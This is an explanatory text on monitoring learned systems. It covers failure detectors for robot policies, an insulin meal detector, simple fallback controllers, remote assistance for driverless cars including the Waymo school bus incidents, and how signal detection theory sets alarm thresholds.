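Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not reliably detect errors, because a learned component can produce a good enough output from an unfamiliar input. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to clean up spills with white and grey towels and then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed, but in some runs it cleaned up the spill despite the unfamiliar color.

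The opposite happened in one of their simulations, where a robot had to put a square on a peg. The task was familiar from training, yet the same network sometimes let the square slip, set it down tilted or failed to pick it up. Robots of this type choose their movements partly at random, so they can make a poor choice in a familiar scene. The training demonstrations contain only successes, so a distance monitor may react to a fallen square, but only after the error has happened.

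Whether unfamiliar conditions cause a robot to fail depends on what has changed. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a simulated robot arm under twelve sets of altered conditions, with 500 runs in each. In one set the objects had a different colour, texture or size, and the robot still succeeded in 97.8% of runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at every altered object would have given 489 false alarms in those 500 runs. In another set the objects were in new positions, and the robot succeeded in only 21% of runs.

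### Disagreement between copies of a model

Another approach is to measure the model's own uncertainty. The measure that needs the least computation is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen output. *SAFE* (2025) tested four such measures on robot *policies*, the networks that choose a robot's movements. On tasks absent from the detectors' training and tuning data, the average AUC was between 54% and 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

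A better method uses an *ensemble*, in which engineers train several versions of a network and give them all the same input. The versions should agree when the training data determine the right action, and are likely to differ when the data do not. The monitor uses the size of the disagreement as its score. Asking a single network for several plans is not equivalent, because the plans may vary widely even when all of them are fine, such as when a robot can pass a box on the left or on the right.

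Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, built small ensembles for large general-purpose policies. Some of these were *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training a second such model from scratch costs too much, so the researchers started from one trained model and trained it further twice, on the same data in a different order. The policies produce a plan by starting with random numbers and shifting them in ten small steps, and at each step the network computes a velocity v, the direction and size of the shift. The monitor compares the velocities of the two copies:

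disagreement = average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

Here s runs from 0 at the first step to 0.9 at the last. A difference in the middle of the process has a weight of 1, and a difference at the last step has a weight of 9, so the copies' final corrections count most.

The tests covered two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, such as putting a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects like fruit in the background. The measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures the monitor detects and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%. The ensemble reached 72% overall and 73% on the real robot. The best alternative, a distance detector, reached 64% overall.

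The ensemble raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the distance detector. If these figures cover the same runs, the ensemble detected about 63% of failures and the distance detector about 70%. The ensemble's advantage was therefore fewer false alarms, and it may have missed more failures.

The second copy added 89 milliseconds to each planning step. With four copies, accuracy on the real robot rose to 78%, but the delay rose to 251 milliseconds. A faster variant compared the model with a version of itself with random noise added to its weights. It reached 68% accuracy with a delay of 29 milliseconds.

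Lee and Har's method also alters the weights at random. It compares the original model with four altered versions, and the robot follows only the original. After the simulated runs, Lee and Har tested the method on a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and now had to do the same with a black cup. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy and the average point at which it detected a failure, as a percentage of the run's length.

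| Method | What it measures | Accuracy, simulation | Alarm, simulation | Accuracy, real arm | Alarm, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | distance from familiar data | 57% | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| RND | distance, learned by a network | 63% | 68% | 91% | 60% |
| ACE | spread of several plans from one model | 71% | 57% | 73% | 33% |
| Sampling | spread of several plans, simpler formula | 71% | 49% | 80% | 48% |
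| Altered copies | disagreement between models | 76% | 56% | 83% | 51% |

The altered copies were the most accurate in simulation, but a distance detector did best on the real arm. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure are more likely to coincide when a robot has only one task. The test on the real arm had only 20 failures, so the exact ranking could be partly luck. The alarm times cover only failures that the method detected, and the simulated averages leave out conditions in which it did very badly.

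Copies of a model can also agree on the wrong action. In the set with objects in new positions, the robot failed in 79% of runs, and the altered copies reached a balanced accuracy of only 61%. Lee and Har note that such policies sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat memorised movements. Slightly altered versions of one model have probably memorised the same movements, so their agreement is weak evidence that the action is right.

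The amount of noise also has to be tuned. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 gave an AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. The researchers chose the value for the real arm using 10 failed runs and 20 successful ones, so although the method requires no training, it seems to need a few failed runs to set the noise level.

### Checks between sensors and over time

A consistency check measures the difference between two quantities that ought to match. Under Schwenger's rule for an aircraft with two altimeters, for example, a difference of 30 metres means that at least one is wrong, but does not show which. A consistency check misses the error when both sources are wrong in the same way, as a camera and a laser scanner may be in fog.

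Robot policies allow a check over time, because many of them plan further ahead than they act. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, describe a policy that plans 50 movements, carries out the first 5 and then makes a new plan. The new plan should roughly continue the old one, so the monitor compares the movements that appear in both:

inconsistency = average over the shared movements of |old plan − new plan|

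If the old plan moves the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the new plan moves it 1 centimetre to the right, the difference is 3 centimetres. A large difference suggests that the policy has lost control. A stuck robot's plans can be perfectly consistent, though, so Ma, Liu and Zhu also measure the size of the planned movements. Very small movements suggest that the robot has frozen, and very large ones that it is moving wildly.

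An earlier method, STAC (2024), draws many plans at each moment and compares their distribution with that of the previous moment. Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 plans, which took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own detector. STAC's alarms usually came after a successful run would have ended. *SAFE* tested STAC with only 10 plans. On unseen tasks, its AUC was 85% for one policy but 48%, no better than guessing, for another. A method whose performance varies this much between policies needs to be tested separately on each one.

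### Insulin and unannounced meals

Some consistency checks use a physical or biological law. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* studies an insulin system in which the unexpected behaviour comes from the user. The controller calculates a small dose every five minutes but relies on the patient to announce meals, which need a larger dose. If the patient eats without announcing it, the pump gives no meal dose and blood glucose can rise too far, even though the sensor, software and pump may all be working as designed.

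When a person with diabetes has rising glucose while receiving little insulin, the combination is suspicious, even though neither a high glucose reading nor a small insulin dose is unusual on its own. A standard physiological model of how insulin moves glucose into cells is used to derive a ratio between the insulin received and the change in glucose. The method calculates this ratio for many pairs of moments and arranges the results in a grid, which it turns into a greyscale image. A small image network then classifies the image as "unannounced meal" or "no meal". Each patient has a separate network.

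The data came from a trial in which patients ate a snack without a meal dose. Of the 12 patients who completed it, 5 had enough usable recordings, covering 55 snacks in total. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would have given 50%. A vision transformer, a standard image model, scored 45% to 63%.

These results are too weak to let the monitor give insulin by itself, because a dose for a meal that nobody ate can push glucose dangerously low. The results may also overstate the network's performance. The researchers made more than 1,500 images per class from the 55 snacks, and if images from one snack were in both the training and the test data, the network may have partly recognised a snack it had already seen. The recordings extend to two hours after eating, and the study does not report how long detection took, so it is unclear how early a patient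 would get the alert.

A fault in the pump or the controller can also produce the same pattern as a forgotten announcement. The monitor can report that glucose and insulin do not fit together, but the patient has to find out why.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Xu and colleagues designed FAIL-Detect, a robot failure detector that learns only from successful runs. Their best version trains a network to convert observations from those runs into standard random noise. An unusual observation produces numbers too large for such noise, so the detector uses the sum of their squares as the failure score. The alarm threshold changes during the run because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be abnormal while the arm moves.

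They tested it on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In some simulated runs, they moved the camera up by 10 centimetres midway. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these averages use the best-scoring version of the detector in each case, and a user could not know beforehand which version that would be. On average, the fastest versions raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. On the real robot, most versions did worse when the scene was unfamiliar and the threshold came from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new scene helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first arrives.

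The detector in *SAFE* also learns from failures. It reads the activity in the last layer of a vision-language-action model and converts it into a score for how likely the robot is to fail. The researchers found that this activity tended to move into the same region whenever the robot was failing, whatever the task. In one version, a small network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and the detector adds up the values, so the score never falls. Reading the activity takes less than a millisecond.

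On unseen simulated tasks, the two versions of *SAFE* had average AUCs of 77% and 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative, which measured distances between the same internal features. That is a modest gain for a method that needs recordings of failures. The researchers also marked by hand when each failure began, and they report that *SAFE* could raise an alarm early in a run, potentially before the failure began. Comparing the alarm time with the start of the failure is more useful to an operator than giving it as a percentage of the run, which does not show whether any of the time budget remains.

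The training labels limit this precision. *SAFE* labels a run as failed from its first second, even if the robot worked normally for most of the run before dropping a pot. Ma, Liu and Zhu argue that this trains the detector to treat normal behaviour as failure, so its alarms come too early or too late. In their method, people mark the moment of failure, but only in the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain. They report that this method detects failures better than existing methods for three policies.

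Changed conditions are a larger problem. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE* on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. With one policy, *SAFE*'s F1 score, averaged over a range of alarm settings, was 0.41. A rule that calls every run a failure would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed. Such a rule is useless in practice, but the comparison shows that *SAFE* missed many failures. The researchers then also trained and calibrated the detector on deliberately altered scenes and instructions, which raised the score to 0.54. With another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the always-failure rule's 0.77.

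A company that buys a policy may not have access to the policy's internal activity. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the movement commands that the policy sends to the robot. It reports that its alarms come before a failure is visible, and that its AUC for early detection is 9 points higher on unseen tasks. If other groups confirm this, buyers could monitor a robot without the developer's help.

### Asking a vision-language model about progress

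A robot can move smoothly and consistently and still do the wrong thing, such as putting a cup in the wrong box. To detect this, a monitor needs information about the task. Some monitors therefore send camera images and a description of the task to a *vision-language model*, a general model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the robot is making progress.

Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two checks. One tracks how the robot's planned movements change over time, to catch erratic behaviour. The other uses a vision-language model to catch steady behaviour that does not complete the task. The work acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. Ma, Liu and Zhu say that camera-based monitors in general cannot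 give early warning, because a mistake has to become visible first. They add that querying a large model at every step takes a lot of computation.

An operator would also like to know what has gone wrong. *SAFE*'s score does not show this, and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a policy's internal features could. On a real robot with five types of failure, the detector named the right type in 54% to 57% of cases on tasks it had trained on, but in only 13% to 22% of cases on new tasks. Guessing would have been right in 20%. An operator supervising a new task may therefore learn from the alarm that something is wrong, but have to use the camera to find out what.

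## When should the machine act by itself, and when should it ask a person?

An operator needs time to find out from a camera what has gone wrong, and the hazard determines how much time there is. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with an obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 13.9²/12, or about 16 metres, to stop. That leaves 44 metres, or about 3.2 seconds, before it must start braking.

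A remote helper is unlikely to solve a problem before a moving car reaches it. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed volunteers who solved traffic problems for an automated car from a desk. The quickest of three input methods took 28 seconds on average. At 50 km/h the car covers 390 metres in that time, so it would have to detect an obstacle more than 400 metres away to get help in time.

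As with the drone in fog, a lower speed gives more time, with 6.5 seconds available at 30 km/h and 21 seconds at 10 km/h. Once the car has stopped, the obstacle no longer limits the time available.

When a hazard leaves less time than a person needs to reply, the machine has to act by itself, even if its software can't tell what the obstacle is. When there is enough time for a reply, asking a person is worthwhile only if the software can't interpret the situation.

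| | Meaning is clear | Meaning is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Short budget | brake or steer automatically | slow down or stop automatically, then ask |
| Long budget | continue automatically | ask a person |

When a hazard is both urgent and ambiguous, the machine's automatic response gives it time to ask a person. Something like this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car and a driverless Waymo taxi hit her. The taxi had been travelling at 17 mph. According to a company statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, it detected her as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Braking by that much at 6 m/s² would take about 0.8 seconds, too little time for a remote person to have helped. The child reported minor injuries. According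 to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the taxi to the kerb.

### A simple controller in reserve

Automatic braking is a good answer to a short budget only if engineers can trust it more than the software it interrupts. Lui Sha described the standard arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

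- The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. In a driverless car, this would be the trained planner.
- The *trusted controller* performs less well but is simple enough to verify. In the example, it brakes in a straight line until the car stops.
- The *switching condition* determines which of them is in command.

The switching condition must hand over while the trusted controller can still succeed. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and Δ the time between two checks. Braking still works if d is at least v²/(2a), and this must remain true at the next check, when the car will be vΔ closer. The planner therefore stays in command as long as

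d − vΔ ≥ v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h with ten checks a second, the trusted controller takes over at about 17.5 metres. A competent planner would normally have braked well before then, so the switch should be rare. The formula assumes the car holds its speed. If it might accelerate, the condition has to use the highest speed the car could reach before the next check. Engineers usually also require some extra distance before the planner resumes control, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

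Engineers can replace the planner's neural network without repeating the proof, as long as the brakes and the condition stay the same, because the condition does not depend on the planner's inner workings. But the condition uses the distance d, so it cannot help if d comes only from a camera network that has missed the obstacle.

In aviation, designs of this type are called *run-time assurance*. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a well-known example, which keeps F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. In this system, the advanced controller is the human pilot. A computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The computer does nothing until the predicted path is about to touch the ground,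 then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

The designers ranked avoiding the ground third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so the system waits until the last safe moment to act. For example, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second and needs roughly 210 metres to pull out at 5 g, ignoring the time needed to roll. A system that stepped in five seconds before the last safe moment would take over at about 840 metres above the ground. It would interrupt many dives that the pilot intended, and pilots would soon want to switch it off.

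In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, told him over the radio to recover, and the automatic system pulled the F-16 up. No alert would have worked because the pilot was unconscious.

Waiting until the last safe moment, however, leaves no margin for an error in the map and no time for a pilot to consider whether the computer is right. The method also needs a recovery manoeuvre that works nearly every time. A fighter has one because the sky above it is usually empty, but a car in traffic may not.

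### When stopping is dangerous

At 100 km/h, the car in the example needs 64 metres to stop. With an obstacle 60 metres ahead, the trusted controller can only slow the car to about 26 km/h before impact. The mistake was driving at 100 km/h with only 60 metres of clear view. One remedy is to plan the fallback in advance. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone's *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* pairs each normal plan with a recovery plan and allows only steps from which the recovery is still possible. When no such step exists, the machine can only choose the least harmful option.

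Stopping can also create a hazard. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but it makes high glucose worse. A lorry that stops in a motorway lane endangers the drivers behind it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that if no remote specialist answers, one of Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. He was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies how they use remote assistants. Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026 mentions a tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt such a car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo says that nobody has ever used the tool outside training, but by creating it the company has acknowledged that a stopped car is not always in a minimal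 risk condition.

Stopping may be safe for one car but not when a whole fleet does it at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. It is defensible for a single car to stop at a dark junction, but these cars all ran similar software and met the same problem at the same time, so together they obstructed traffic.

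Designers can try to prevent this with a rule against blocking traffic, but that rule can override a necessary stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a case. The company's software included features to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they might be in its way and drove past it. Waymo knew of 12 citations between late September and mid-November. It updated all affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 of them in December. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

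### Robots that ask for help

If a machine can wait safely, it can ask a person when it is uncertain. The level of uncertainty that triggers a question should be high enough that frequent questions don't defeat the purpose of automation, but low enough that the machine doesn't act on guesses.

KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), sets the threshold with conformal prediction. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method works as follows:

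1. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability.
2. Beforehand, engineers have chosen a limit q by the same ranking that sets the safety margin of a forecast. Here the ranked scores come from tasks whose right answers they know, and each score is 1 minus the probability of the right action.
3. In operation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

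With 99 calibration tasks and an acceptable error rate ε of 0.15, q is the 85th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, the robot picks it up without asking. A smaller ε makes q larger, so the robot keeps more actions and the person has to answer more often.

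The method guarantees that the right action is among the remaining ones in at least 85% of tasks, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. The robot will succeed that often only if the person also chooses correctly every time. A later paper, *Introspective Planning* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), reports that the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions when it first retrieves written reasoning about similar tasks, though it still relies on the person's answers.

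A robot can also learn when to ask from the times people stepped in. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), a robot copies human demonstrations and then keeps learning from corrections while it works. During the first round, a person watches the robot constantly and takes over when something looks wrong. The researchers label the moments just before each takeover as failures, so they can collect examples of failure without the robot having to break anything.

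From the second round on, the person watches only when the monitor requests supervision. The monitor uses a learned model to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It sends a request if these futures are too far from the demonstrations, or if a classifier has predicted failure in several of the most recent steps. The person then watches and decides whether to take over.

After three rounds, the robot and its supervisor together packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of attempts and assembled gears in 82.9%, both on real hardware. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method, they succeeded in 57.5% and 70.0%. The researchers kept the number of interventions similar for the two methods, but theirs also needed a person to watch the whole first round.

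The timing of the requests was less impressive. The researchers compared the periods the monitor flagged with those people had marked as failures, dividing the overlap by the total period marked by either. A perfect match would score 1. The monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on the four tasks, better than the three alternatives but still low. Many requests therefore seem to have come when a person saw no failure, or to have covered only part of one. The high success rates depended on a supervisor who could handle these mismatches after being called.

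### Three ways to answer a car

The form of the answer matters too. Nick, Käppler and Deml, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared three forms with 18 participants aged 19 to 35. Each participant sat in front of three screens, which showed a recorded drive, information about the vehicle, and a plan of the road on which to write with a pen. There were six situations, such as roadworks and narrow streets, and every participant solved all six with each method:

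- In *perception modification*, the participant tells the car what the obstacle is by choosing "free", "static object" or "dynamic object".
- In *trajectory guidance*, the participant draws the path the car should take.
- In *waypoint setting*, the participant taps a series of points for the car to pass through.

| | Perception modification | Trajectory guidance | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from accepting the request to submitting the answer (s) | 28.1 | 33.6 | 36.3 |
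| Workload (1 to 21, lower is better) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. The study's abstract reports no significant differences in workload or usability either, but its results section reports significantly lower workload for perception modification than for the other two methods, and significantly higher usability for drawing a path than for setting waypoints. Participants liked setting waypoints least, partly because nobody had told them how many points to set or how far apart.

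These results are a reason to prefer one of the first two methods, but the study had too few participants to choose between them. Nick and colleagues say at least 36 are needed. Participants also saw the same six videos three times and became faster with practice.

The study reports how long people took and how they felt about the task, but not whether their answers were right. This is a serious gap for the method with the lowest workload. If someone labels a real obstacle "free", that answer replaces the information the car would need to detect the mistake, whereas if someone draws a path through a parked lorry, the car can detect the mistake with its own sensors.

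### How a Waymo car requests help

Waymo's letter describes a procedure for ambiguous situations on the road:

1. The driving software sends a request when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without it.
2. A dispatch system passes the request to an available agent who has the certification for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the situation and answers a question or suggests a path. Simpler requests concern matters such as whether the car is clean or occupied.
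4. Meanwhile the software keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. In the "vast majority" of cases, it resolves the question before the agent replies.
5. If an answer arrives, the software uses or rejects it, and the agent returns to the pool.

According to the letter, the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds". This is much faster than the half-minute in Karlsruhe, but Waymo's agents are trained, and many of their tasks are probably simpler than drawing a path. Markey also asked for the worst-case delay, which the letter does not give. The letter specifies that the car must avoid imminent collisions by itself, without relying on agents, so the procedure follows the sorting rule.

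Waymo presents the car's ability to reject an agent's suggestions as the main safeguard. *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the company's position, says the driving system "can decide to use or reject" what an agent provides. The letter to Markey adds that the system is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe in current conditions. It gives the example of a video in which a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

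### The school bus in Austin

Five weeks before the letter, an incident in Austin, Texas, tested this safeguard. The facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March and still marked preliminary in September.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped.

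A Waymo car with nobody in it was approaching from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

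The car followed the sorting rule correctly up to the point where the agent answered. It stopped without help, which gave it plenty of time, and then asked the agent what its sensor data meant. The failure was at the fifth of the six links, the decision. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Its account does not include the quality of the pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked at them or whether the passing traffic influenced the answer. The agent was in the United States, so this case does not support the common suspicion that such errors come from staff abroad.

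The car then failed to reject unsafe advice. There are two ways to reconcile this with the company's claim, and the NTSB account does not establish which is correct. The software may have checked only whether anything was in the car's path, in which case it would have let the car drive on if no child was in the road at that moment. The claim would then hold for paths that would hit a cyclist, but not for answers about what a signal means. Alternatively, the software may have been meant to check the answer against its own view of the bus, and that check failed.

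The second type of check would be difficult in any case. Waymo says its software settles most questions before a person replies. A person's answer therefore matters mainly when the software is still uncertain, which is also when it has the least independent evidence for rejecting a wrong answer. The car can check a path through a cyclist against its own measurements of the cyclist, but the agent's answer about the lights on a bus was meant to supply information the car lacked.

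A human driver might not have done better. Five of them did the same thing that morning, and School Bus Fleet, citing local television, reports that Austin's schools have recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers also make far more trips, so we can't infer much about rates from these counts. Waymo's chief safety officer maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that they commit violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Both claims are hard to check because there are no published figures for violations per encounter.

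The incident also came after the November software update, which had addressed a different fault. On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether that update was an adequate remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. In a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. Neither report gives the number of incidents in which an agent's answer played a part.

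Waymo also had a larger-scale fallback, which was to keep its cars off the road in Austin while school buses were operating. The Austin school district had asked it to do this, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had weeks to decide, and the meaning of the recorded violations was clear. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for suspending service in such a case, and whether outsiders should have a say.

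### Who prevails when they disagree

An F-16 pilot has command until the last safe moment, when the computer takes over, and even then the pilot can override it. In driverless vehicles, the order is reversed, and the machine has the final say over the person's advice. The companies' letters to Markey differ mainly in how much a remote person can do:

| Company | What the remote person can do | What the vehicle can refuse |
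|---|---|---|
| Aurora | give information or advice | any suggestion it cannot carry out safely |
| May Mobility | suggest or approve driving choices | can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion |
| Motional | approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | any manoeuvre that its sensors show to be unsafe |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | direct control, which the vehicle's system must grant |
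| Waymo | answer questions and suggest paths | any advice |
| Zoox | assess the scene or suggest a path | decides whether and how to follow guidance |

These rules treat both "go" and "stop" as advice that the vehicle may or may not follow. When a vehicle is safely stopped, there is a good case for treating them differently, because a wrong "stop" causes a minute's delay, while a wrong "go" can kill someone. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then go only if the probability that the bus's signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that probability starts at 50% and agents give the wrong answer in 2% of cases, one "No" reduces it to 2%, which is still 20 times too high. A second "No" from another agent reduces it to 0.04%, which is below the threshold.

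The second answer helps this much only if the two agents' mistakes are independent. If both look at the same blurred picture, they may well make the same mistake. It would be better to use a later picture or a different camera, or to wait until the bus drives away.

A stricter rule would let either the car or the remote agent keep the vehicle stopped and require both to agree before it moves. This would have prevented the violation in Austin if the car's own software had to confirm that the signals were off. But a car that needs its own confirmation can remain stuck when its perception is the problem, as the taxis in San Francisco were. Companies employ remote agents largely so that a person can overrule the car's decision to stay stopped, and any rule that makes this harder will leave more cars standing in the road. It seems sensible to accept those delays at school buses and level crossings,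 where moving wrongly is much worse than waiting, and to rely on a single answer for a misplaced traffic cone.

It is hard to tell how often remote advice goes wrong. Markey asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Crash reports would not include an event like the one in Austin, because there was no crash. The Austin event became known because the school bus carried cameras.

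## How many false alarms can an operator tolerate?

The remote agent in Austin gave a wrong answer about a real hazard, but most alerts an operator receives are false alarms, because hazards are rare and monitors make mistakes. After checking fifty false alarms, an operator may be slow to look at the next alert, or may ignore it.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes any observer that has to decide whether a signal is present. If there is a hazard, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no hazard, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together.

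A monitor's scores tend to be higher when there is a hazard, but scores with and without a hazard overlap. The *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average score with a hazard and the average without one, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The *threshold* is the score at which the monitor raises an alert. Engineers can lower it to get more hits, but they also get more false alarms. To improve one without making the other worse, they need a higher d′, which means better sensors or better software.

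The best threshold depends on how rare the hazard is and what each error costs. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the monitor should raise an alert whenever

P(score if hazard) / P(score if no hazard) ≥ [P(no hazard) / P(hazard)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The alert threshold should be higher when the hazard is rare and lower when missing it would have serious consequences. Raising the threshold also delays the alert, as it does with the fog detector. Jones describes this trade-off for collision warnings in cars in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*.

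### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor classifies a machine as safe or hazardous once a minute. It detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe minutes, and one minute in 10,000 contains a hazard. In 10,000 minutes it will produce, on average, 0.95 correct alerts and about 100 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, is 0.95/100.94, or about 0.9%. For each machine, the operator gets an average of 4.8 false alarms per eight-hour shift and one correct alert about every 22 shifts.

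For half of the alerts to be right, false alarms must be as rare as hits. With the hit rate still at 95%, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. That requires a d′ of about 5.4, compared with 4.0 for the original monitor. If the engineers can't improve the monitor, they can only move the threshold:

| Hazards detected | False alarms per 8 hours | Alerts that are right | Best threshold if one miss is as bad as |
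|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8 | 0.9% | 2,600 false alarms |
| 92% | 2.5 | 1.8% | 1,000 false alarms |
| 54% | 0.03 | 50% | 6 false alarms |

On these assumptions, a designer who thinks a crash is thousands of times as bad as a wasted check is right to choose the top row, even though more than 99% of the alerts will be false.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. The problem is at least as serious for monitors of learned components. Römer and colleagues' robot-monitoring ensemble detected about 63% of failures and flagged 19% of successful runs. If a robot failed in 1 in 100 runs, about 3% of the alerts from a monitor with those rates would be correct.

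### Two detectors in series

The cost formula treats the alert as if it were the action. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the more common arrangement, in which an automatic monitor alerts a person who then makes a decision of their own. If the person looks only when alerted,

joint hit rate = monitor's hit rate × share of true alerts the person acts on

joint false-alarm rate = monitor's false-alarm rate × share of false alerts the person acts on

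This works well with a careful operator. If the operator acts on 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, the monitor and operator together detect 85.5% of hazards. About 15% of the operator's interventions are then justified, compared with 0.9% of the monitor's alerts.

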